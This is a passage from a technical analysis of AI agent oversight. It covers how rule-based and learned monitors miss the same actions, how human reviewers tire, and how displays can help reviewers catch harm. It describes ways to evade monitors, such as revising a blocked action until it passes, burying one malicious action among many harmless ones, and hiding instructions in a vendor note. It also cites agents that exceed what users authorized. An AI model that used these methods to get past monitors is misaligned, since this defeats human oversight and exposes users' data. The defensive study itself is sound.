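If both monitors receive only this text, each is as likely to flag it when the purpose is repair as when it is theft. They are also equally likely to disagree in either case, so a disagreement is no evidence of theft. If one use in 1,000 is a theft, a monitor is most accurate when it always clears the command, but if both monitors do this, they miss every theft.

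To avoid repeated calls to the judge, Yang tried reusing its verdict on the most similar earlier action, and ran into a related problem. On 98 intent-dependent actions, the reused verdict was right about 58% of the time, roughly as often as always guessing the most common verdict would be. The closest match to a theft was often a harmless action with almost the same text.

More context helps a model only if the model uses it. *SAFETY SENTRY* tested this by presenting the same actions with and without a short note about the user that changed the correct response. For instance, a cautious user might want to confirm every irreversible change, while another has approved such changes in advance. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 72.5% without the note to 56.5% with it, and GPT-5.5's fell from 69.6% to 52.2%.

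The accuracy of a small model trained on examples with notes fell only from 88.4% to 87.0%. When the researchers removed those examples from its training data, its accuracy dropped by about 13 points on actions with notes but barely changed on actions without them. A developer who adds the user's preferences to a learned monitor's input should therefore test whether changing those preferences changes the verdict.

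Harm can also come from a series of steps that are each permitted. An agent might read a file of passwords, encode its contents and then send the result to an outside address. The May version of AgentTrust includes a tracker for seven such sequences. Turning it off changed none of the results, because both collections present each action on its own. The tests therefore don't measure how well the tracker works, or how often the rules and the judge would both clear every step of an attack.

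A monitor that reads the whole conversation has a better chance of noticing problems that involve more than one call. In *LEANGUARD*, some of the judge's objections concerned a limit on the total data a customer could add, or the need to collect every item before making an exchange. The formal rules did not cover these requirements, and the judge would have had little chance of noticing them if it had received only one call at a time.

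### How a pair loses its diversity

Developers can make two different monitors more alike without meaning to. In the June version of AgentTrust, the judge model's verdicts on fixed-signature threats become new rules, so the system can handle the next such action without calling the judge. When Yang simulated this by replaying stored verdicts over 30 streams of 1,500 actions each, the share of actions that needed the judge fell from 50% to 44%.

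The new rules catch only what the judge has already caught. In the earlier example with independent misses, the learned monitor alone flags 34 of 100 risky actions and both monitors miss 6. If a developer turns 17 of those 34 catches into rules, disagreements on risky actions fall from 43 to 26. If the developer turns all 34 into rules, disagreements fall to 9. Both monitors still miss the same 6 actions, while φ rises from 0 to 0.17 and then to 0.60.

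Adding rules for unsafe actions the judge caught saves money and protects against the judge clearing a similar action later. But it doesn't help catch the unsafe actions that both monitors miss. Because the new rules make the monitors disagree less often, a developer who tracks only the number of disagreements might think the monitors are missing less.

Rules written by a person can have the same weakness. Yang found in October that adding a set of rules for cloud services lowered the rules' own miss rate by 20% but caught none of the actions that all the monitors had previously missed. A developer writing new rules would do better to start from actions that all the monitors are known to have missed than from the rules' misses alone.

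For intent-dependent threats, the June system stores past verdicts and shows similar ones to the judge as examples. Storing every verdict raised accuracy on the 98 actions only from 70% to 72%, and the judge got worse in one category because it repeated its old mistakes. Yang then stored a verdict only if Sonnet and Opus agreed on it, which raised accuracy to 84%. About 97% of the stored verdicts were then correct, up from 70%. Both models made the remaining errors, and the judge now sees those errors as examples. Yang also acknowledges the risk that the new rules and the stored examples both come from the same judge.

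The system in *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with no rules and receives the correct answer for half of the actions after each round. A language model proposes new rules from its past failures, and fixed code rejects any that contradict each other. Because the rules are based on correct answers, they can in principle catch dangers that the judge would clear.

At run time, however, VEPA uses a judge only when no active rule applies, so no action gets two independent verdicts and there are no disagreements to send to a person. The judge also receives the current rules. By the end of the three main tests, active rules covered 80% to 89% of new actions. On a mixed stream of covered actions, VEPA had an F1 score of about 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the best alternative. F1 accounts for both false positives and false negatives and has a maximum of 1.

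The rules and the judge also depend on the same model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite first converts the action into a record with fields such as the data, recipient and purpose, which the rules are applied to, and then judges whatever the rules do not cover. If it fails to recognize that `staff_copy` contains home addresses, a rule against sending confidential data outside the company will not apply, and the model will probably miss the danger as a judge too. Missing information can also trigger the wrong rule, because a condition such as "the recipient is not external" counts as true when the recipient is unknown, unless the rule excludes unknown values.

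A rule that allows actions can make a blind spot last. VEPA activates a rule once its estimated error rate is more likely than not below 5%, which takes 13 correct examples if there are no wrong ones. Suppose that one in 100 actions fitting such a rule is dangerous. Thirteen random examples then have an 88% chance of all being harmless, and the true error rate of 1% is well within the limit. Once the rule is active, the judge never receives the dangerous action. Nguyen and colleagues let developers set a stricter limit for rules that allow actions, but used the same limit for both kinds of rule in their experiments.

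The system in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* keeps more of the model's second opinion. Its fixed checks can overrule the model but cannot approve a change by themselves. Every change that passes them still goes to the model, which can object even when a rule is too permissive. The changes are edits to prompts rather than agent actions, and the system tests each edit again after applying it.

Over about fifty rounds of editing, the system logged 13 rejections or reversals. In six of them, the edit had passed both the fixed checks and the model, and only the new test showed that it had made performance worse. One edit cut the share of passed tests from 88.9% to 33.3%. These six cases are equivalent to joint misses, and there may have been others, because many test sets had fewer than 20 cases.

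Repeated attempts can make such misses more likely. When the model rejects an edit, the program that wrote it receives the objections and can revise it up to three times. According to the paper, an edit that passes on the third attempt may be better, or it may only be more acceptable to that model. An agent that learns why a monitor blocked its action could likewise end up with a harmful version of the action that both monitors approve.

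Testing a prompt edit after applying it is safe because the system can restore the old prompt, but an agent cannot take back personnel records it has sent to a stranger. For some other actions, a developer can get similar evidence in advance by running the action on a copy. For example, running a cleanup script on a copied database would show which records the script deletes, even if both monitors had cleared it.

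## Disagreement alarms in working systems and the people who review them

When researchers test monitors, somebody decides in advance which actions are dangerous, whereas in breast screening a biopsy can show afterwards whether the patient has cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a German study in which software alerted radiologists when they had read a scan as normal but the software rated it highly suspicious. These disagreements were between a person and a model, not between written rules and a model, but the study recorded how many led to a cancer diagnosis.

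### Alerts in breast screening

In the German program, two radiologists read each scan independently. If either finds it suspicious, a group of radiologists decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. During the study, at least one of the two used the software for 260,739 women. The software tagged 59% of their scans as normal, rated 1.5% highly suspicious and left the rest unclassified. An alert appeared only after the radiologist had made a first judgment. It marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject the alert.

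| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Scans the software rated highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Alerts shown, because the radiologist had read the scan as normal | 2,233 |
| Alerts the radiologist accepted | 1,077 |
| Women recalled after an accepted alert | 541 |
| Cancers found | 204 |

The yield was 9.1%, or one cancer for every 11 alerts. Radiologists found cancer in 0.64% of all the women in this group, so cancer was about 14 times as common among the alerts. Radiologists spent longer on highly suspicious scans, with a median of 99 seconds compared with 30 seconds for scans without a rating.

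The true yield may be higher, because radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts and nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues plan to use two to three years of follow-up to find out. Follow-up can also reveal cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, since many tumors later cause symptoms or show up on another scan. Agent developers can't count on finding missed errors this way, because stolen salary data, for example, may never be traced to the export that released it.

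The other radiologist might have caught some of the 204 cancers without an alert. But after adjusting for who read the scan and how the software rated it, Eisemann and colleagues found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, while the recall rate barely changed. The alerts led to 0.8 cancer detections per 1,000 women, so they could account for most of the difference. The estimated difference is uncertain (0.3 to 1.7 extra cancers per 1,000), and radiologists chose when to use the software, so this was not a randomized trial. Also, 61 of the 204 were an early form of cancer that might never have harmed the patient.

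Disagreements in the other direction were much less productive. Radiologists referred 8,032 women whose scans the software had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer, about one in 400. As with the two monitors in the earlier example, the value of a disagreement depended heavily on which side raised the flag. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal, radiologists would have had 57% less to read, and the detection rate would have been 16.7% higher than without the software, rather than 17.6% higher. But the 20 women would have gone undiagnosed at that screening.

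### Malware detectors of different kinds

The best figures on how often a rule-based detector and a trained model miss the same case come from computer security. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, tested detectors on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless software packages from NPM, a public registry for JavaScript code. GuardDog applies written rules, such as checking whether code sends sensitive data to the network. IntelGuard gives a language model examples of known malware similar to the new code and asks it to judge that code. SocketAI uses the same language model without the examples.

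The study gives the share of malware that at least one detector in a pair caught and, for some pairs, the share that both caught. The other figures in the table follow from these shares and each detector's own results.

| Malicious packages | GuardDog and IntelGuard | GuardDog and SocketAI |
|---|---|---|
| GuardDog misses | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| The learned detector misses | 6.2% | 55.6% |
| Both miss, expected if independent | 0.6% | 5.6% |
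| Both miss, observed | 2.6% | 4.9% |
| φ | 0.27 | −0.05 |
| Only one flags | 11.1% | 56.0% |

GuardDog and IntelGuard missed the same packages about four times as often as they would have if their misses were independent. They were still the better pair, with 166 joint misses compared with 312 for GuardDog and SocketAI. A person reviewing their disagreements would also have had to recognize about 710 malicious packages, compared with about 3,590 for the other pair. The φ near zero for GuardDog and SocketAI was no advantage, because SocketAI missed more than half of the malware. Since both learned detectors used the same model, the examples of known malware probably explain much of the difference, though Guo and colleagues also point to SocketAI's instructions for the model to question whether suspicious code is really malicious.

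GuardDog and IntelGuard also both flagged the same 29 harmless packages, when about 3 would be expected if their false alarms were independent. A system that blocks whatever both monitors flag will therefore stop more harmless actions than one would estimate by assuming independence.

Some malicious packages insert harmful content into web pages in the user's browser. Both detectors missed some of these because all the detectors were designed to analyze code meant to run on a server. GuardDog caught 27% of these packages and IntelGuard 62.5%, although both caught well over 90% of packages that steal data. The true number of joint misses may be higher than 166, because experts confirmed that packages were malicious by examining the places that GuardDog and another rule-based tool had flagged. They could have discarded some malware whose harmful code lay elsewhere.

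Older studies of antivirus engines show how much the benefit of pairing two detectors depends on which two are paired. These engines recognize malware by signatures, patterns taken from known samples. *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* (Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues, 2009) tested 32 engines on 1,599 samples. Of the 496 possible pairs, 91 (18%) caught every sample between them, and 163 (33%) did better than the best single engine. *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?* (Cukier, Gashi and colleagues, 2013) repeated the test on 922 newer samples. Even without the seven weakest engines, fewer than 12% of pairs caught every sample between them, and some malware got past as many as 31 of the remaining 35 engines on the same day. Neither study measured false alarms.

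Gashi and colleagues found that antivirus engines also stopped detecting some malware they had previously caught, possibly because the vendor had deleted a signature that caused false alarms. One engine stopped detecting 586 samples. A developer should therefore recount joint misses after each change to a monitor's rules.

Against new attacks, a rule-based monitor and a learned one together may catch little more than the learned one alone. *AI ATAC 1* (2023), an evaluation of commercial malware detectors, found that signature-based tools caught about 4% of never-before-seen malware, while learned tools caught about ten times as much. If a learned tool catches 40%, adding a signature-based tool can raise the total to at most 44%, leaving at least 56% missed by both. On publicly known malware, the signature-based tools did as well as the learned ones or better.

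### Two stages of one classifier

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, produces two verdicts on some agent actions, but both come from the same model. Fixed rules first let routine actions through. The model then acts as a fast filter on the rest, giving a yes-or-no answer under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, it receives the same prompt with a different final instruction, reasons about the case and makes the final decision.

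Together, this monitor's two stages had the error rates given earlier, 0.4% false alarms on 10,000 real calls and 17% misses on 52 overeager actions (in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorized). The fast filter alone had 8.5% false alarms and 6.6% misses. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside, adding the reasoning stage raised misses from 1.8% to 5.7%. Readers can calculate from these rates how often the stages differed.

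| Test set | Fast filter flags | Both stages flag | Only the fast filter flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls | 850 | 40 | 810 (8.1%) |
| 52 overeager actions | about 49 | about 43 | 5 or 6 (10%) |
| 1,000 artificial data thefts | 982 | 943 | 39 (3.9%) |

A disagreement between the stages is therefore almost no evidence of danger. Disagreements were only about 1.3 times as common among overeager actions as among real calls, and about half as common among data thefts. If one call in 1,000 were overeager, a reviewer would read nearly 800 disputed calls to find one, hardly better than picking calls at random. In the earlier example of a rule-based and a learned monitor with independent misses, reading about 36 disputed calls was enough. The figure of 1.3 is very uncertain because it is based on just 5 or 6 overeager actions, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about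 0.4 to 3.

The weak signal makes sense because both stages have the same information and training. They differ mainly in how cautious they are and whether they reason first, so a disagreement often means only that the fast filter was too cautious. The reasoning stage receives only actions the filter flagged, so it cannot correct the filter's misses. This arrangement reduces false alarms with little extra computation, but Anthropic doesn't use the disagreements to decide when to ask a person. If the filter flags an action and the reasoning stage clears it, the system runs it. When the system blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer route. A person takes over after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

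Auto mode adds more diversity with a separate probe that looks for planted instructions in the web pages and files the agent reads. The classifier never receives this material, so text that deceives the agent cannot deceive the classifier directly. An attack has to get past the probe and then lead to an action that the classifier approves. Anthropic gives no figures for how often the probe and classifier fail together.

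### People and the classifier on the same commands

Sending an action to a person when the monitors disagree also helps only if that person notices the danger. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. They stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%).

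Anthropic also counted the cases where only one of them stopped the command, which is enough to fill in all four outcomes.

| | Tester stops | Tester approves |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocks | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allows | 6 | 110 |

The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, where a second check was most needed. Using these inattentive testers as a second monitor alongside the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

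Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester received only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people at different points in a session, not the same people as they tire. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, and the testers were not protecting their own projects. But ordinary users behave similarly, approving 97% of permission prompts. In June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

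The testers, however, were reviewing a long series of mostly harmless requests rather than disagreements, with nothing to suggest that any one deserved more attention. The radiologists in PRAIM got rare alerts that each pointed to a specific place, and they changed their minds on 48% of them. They were also trained for the task, so the two groups' rates aren't directly comparable. In Claude Code, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, which suggests that they read more carefully when a request is unusual and its content matters to them.

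Relying on the classifier is now normal. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan by November 12, 2026. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### When more review makes a system less safe

If reviewers tire, sending them more actions can let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this for a guard that gives each action a risk score and asks a person about every action above a threshold. After ℓ reviews, the person catches a dangerous action with probability

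r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here C is the person's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before they start to tire. If C is 25, the person catches everything up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onward.

Lowering the threshold lets fewer dangerous actions skip review, but the extra reviews make the reviewer less reliable. Turan simulated this trade-off with 125 mostly difficult coding actions, 83 of which needed approval or blocking.

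| Capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through | Dangerous actions that get through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. If the guard sends 88% of routine actions to a person with a capacity of 25 reviews, that person has done 44 reviews after 50 harmless actions, and the malicious action has about a 40% chance of approval. If the guard sends only 26%, the person has done 13 reviews and still catches the malicious action. With enough harmless actions, the attack works at the lower rate too.

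Turan acknowledges that these results follow from an assumed curve and proposes a study with real reviewers to measure it. Anthropic's experiment supports a decline but suggests the curve is far too optimistic. In the model, a fresh reviewer catches everything and an exhausted one still catches 20%, which is more than Anthropic's testers caught on average.

Reviewing actions when the monitors disagree sends people a much smaller share of actions than in Turan's simulations. But a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would still need to recover about 60 times to read all 1,530 disagreements in the earlier example with full attention. An attacker could also try to cause harmless disagreements, so a developer should watch for sudden increases rather than simply ask the same person to read faster.

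Turan also tested whether reviewers agree on which actions are risky, using three language models that played a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded person. They sorted the 125 actions into safe, needing approval and blocked, with a kappa of 0.52, which is moderate agreement but does not measure agreement among people. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. The three human experts who labeled the NPM packages agreed more closely (an average kappa of 0.78), but on a narrower question. If a team's reviewers differ as much as Turan's models did, the outcome of many disagreements between monitors will depend on who is on duty.

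### Showing reviewers the consequences

A better display may help people catch more. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what happened earlier. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer can see the danger only in the file's history, much as with `tmp_17`.

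Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful requests. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| Display | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
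| The same facts arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last display puts the user's restriction at the top and connects the earlier steps to the pending action. For the invoices, it shows that the attachment came from the raw rows and that the auditor would receive it. It doesn't indicate whether this breaks the user's instructions.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from arranging them is uncertain. Harmful approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower after adjustment, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each display. The volunteers may also have been unusually alert, because half of their requests were harmful, compared with only about one in 36 disagreements in the earlier example.

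### How many risky actions reviewers stop

The catch rates from these experiments show how much review on disagreement depends on the reviewer. In the example of 100,000 actions, 100 are risky. With independent misses, the system blocks the 51 that both monitors flag, runs the 6 that both miss and sends 43 to a person. If reviewers catch a share r of those, the number stopped is

51 + 43 × r

At φ = 0.4, the system blocks 58 actions, runs 13 and sends 29 to a person. If that person stops a fraction r of the 29, the total number stopped is 58 + 29 × r.

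| Reviewers' catch rate | Where the rate comes from | Stopped, independent misses | Stopped, φ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 53 | 59 |
| 14% | All of Anthropic's testers | 57 | 62 |
| 45% | Volunteers with a short description | 70 | 71 |
| 76% | Volunteers with the consequence display | 84 | 80 |
| 100% | A perfect reviewer | 94 | 87 |

Blocking everything the learned monitor flags would stop 85 risky actions. To stop more, reviewers must catch over 79% of the risky actions they receive if the two monitors' misses are independent, and over 93% if the misses are correlated at φ = 0.4. Reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would release many risky actions that the learned monitor had correctly flagged.

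When reviewers catch fewer than half of the risky actions sent to them, a pair of monitors with more joint misses stops more risky actions overall. As noted earlier, each additional joint miss comes with one more risky action that both monitors flag, which the system blocks without review. Poor reviewers would probably have released that action. A developer with such reviewers would gain more from improving the review, or from blocking some disputed actions automatically, than from making the monitors' errors more independent.

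Good reviewers help in a different way, by releasing most of the harmless actions. With the consequence display, volunteers refused 14% of harmless requests. At that rate, the system in the example would stop about 216 harmless actions, compared with about 500 if it followed the learned monitor alone. It would still stop nearly as many risky ones (84 compared with 85, if misses are independent). At 33 seconds each, the reviews would take about 14 hours. Whether they are worth that time depends on how much a needless block disrupts the work. In Claude Code, the agent often needs only one more attempt after such a block, which favors automatic blocking.

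### What to show a reviewer

A reviewer needs to know why the monitors disagreed, but an alert often contains too little information to explain it. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that checks agents' reasoning and actions for possible departures from the user's instructions. A flag means only that the actions need review. The alert gives either a category or no reason at all, so developers must keep their own records of what the agent did. The action may also have finished before the alert arrives, in which case the reviewer's job is to limit the damage.

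For the export of `staff_copy`, after a request for a head count, a useful display might contain the following.

| Item | What the reviewer reads |
|---|---|
| The user's exact request | How many people work in each department? |
| The exact action and its status | Copy all of `staff_copy` to a shared folder; waiting |
| The rule-based monitor's verdict and reason | Cleared, because the table is not on the list of sensitive tables |
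| The learned monitor's verdict and reason | Flagged, because a head count does not require a full copy |
| The consequence | Anyone who can open the folder could read the whole table |
| Missing evidence | What the table contains, and who can open the folder |

Reviewers need to know why a monitor cleared an action as much as why one flagged it. Without the reason for a clearance, a reviewer might take the rule-based monitor's verdict as evidence that the table is safe, when no rule covers it. A reviewer who knows that evidence is missing can look for it by opening the table, which would settle most of the question.

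The agent's own explanation should not be the main evidence. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from its classifier so that the agent cannot argue for its own action. Including those messages and the results of tool calls made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. People may be just as easy to persuade. The display in the invoice experiment also takes its facts from a separate record of what the agent did. Information about the agent's surroundings can help, though. After the safety company Apollo Research found attacks that got past auto mode, Anthropic gave the classifier information such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks that Anthropic had never received, the classifier then caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

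A system could also hide the monitors' verdicts until the reviewer has made a first judgment, as the software in PRAIM did with its alerts. Eisemann and colleagues expect this order to make radiologists less likely to follow the software automatically. Reviews would take longer. Reviewers of agent actions would already know that the monitors disagreed, because that is why the action was sent to them, but they wouldn't know which monitor had flagged it.

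Missing evidence can also be a reason to ask a person to review an action when neither monitor has flagged it. The monitor behind the consequence display returns "unknown" if its record of a file's history is incomplete. In a test with 120 harmful actions, it flagged 107, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknown cases to a person, along with a statement of what is missing. Blocking them all interferes with harmless tasks. When the researchers hid part of the record from the monitor, the share of these tasks that one agent completed fell from 83% to 77%.

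If a monitor had to report that it could not identify the contents of `tmp_17`, a person could check the table before an export that neither monitor would have flagged. Requesting a review for every table with unknown contents would soon exhaust the reviewers, so a developer might request one only when the data is about to leave the database.
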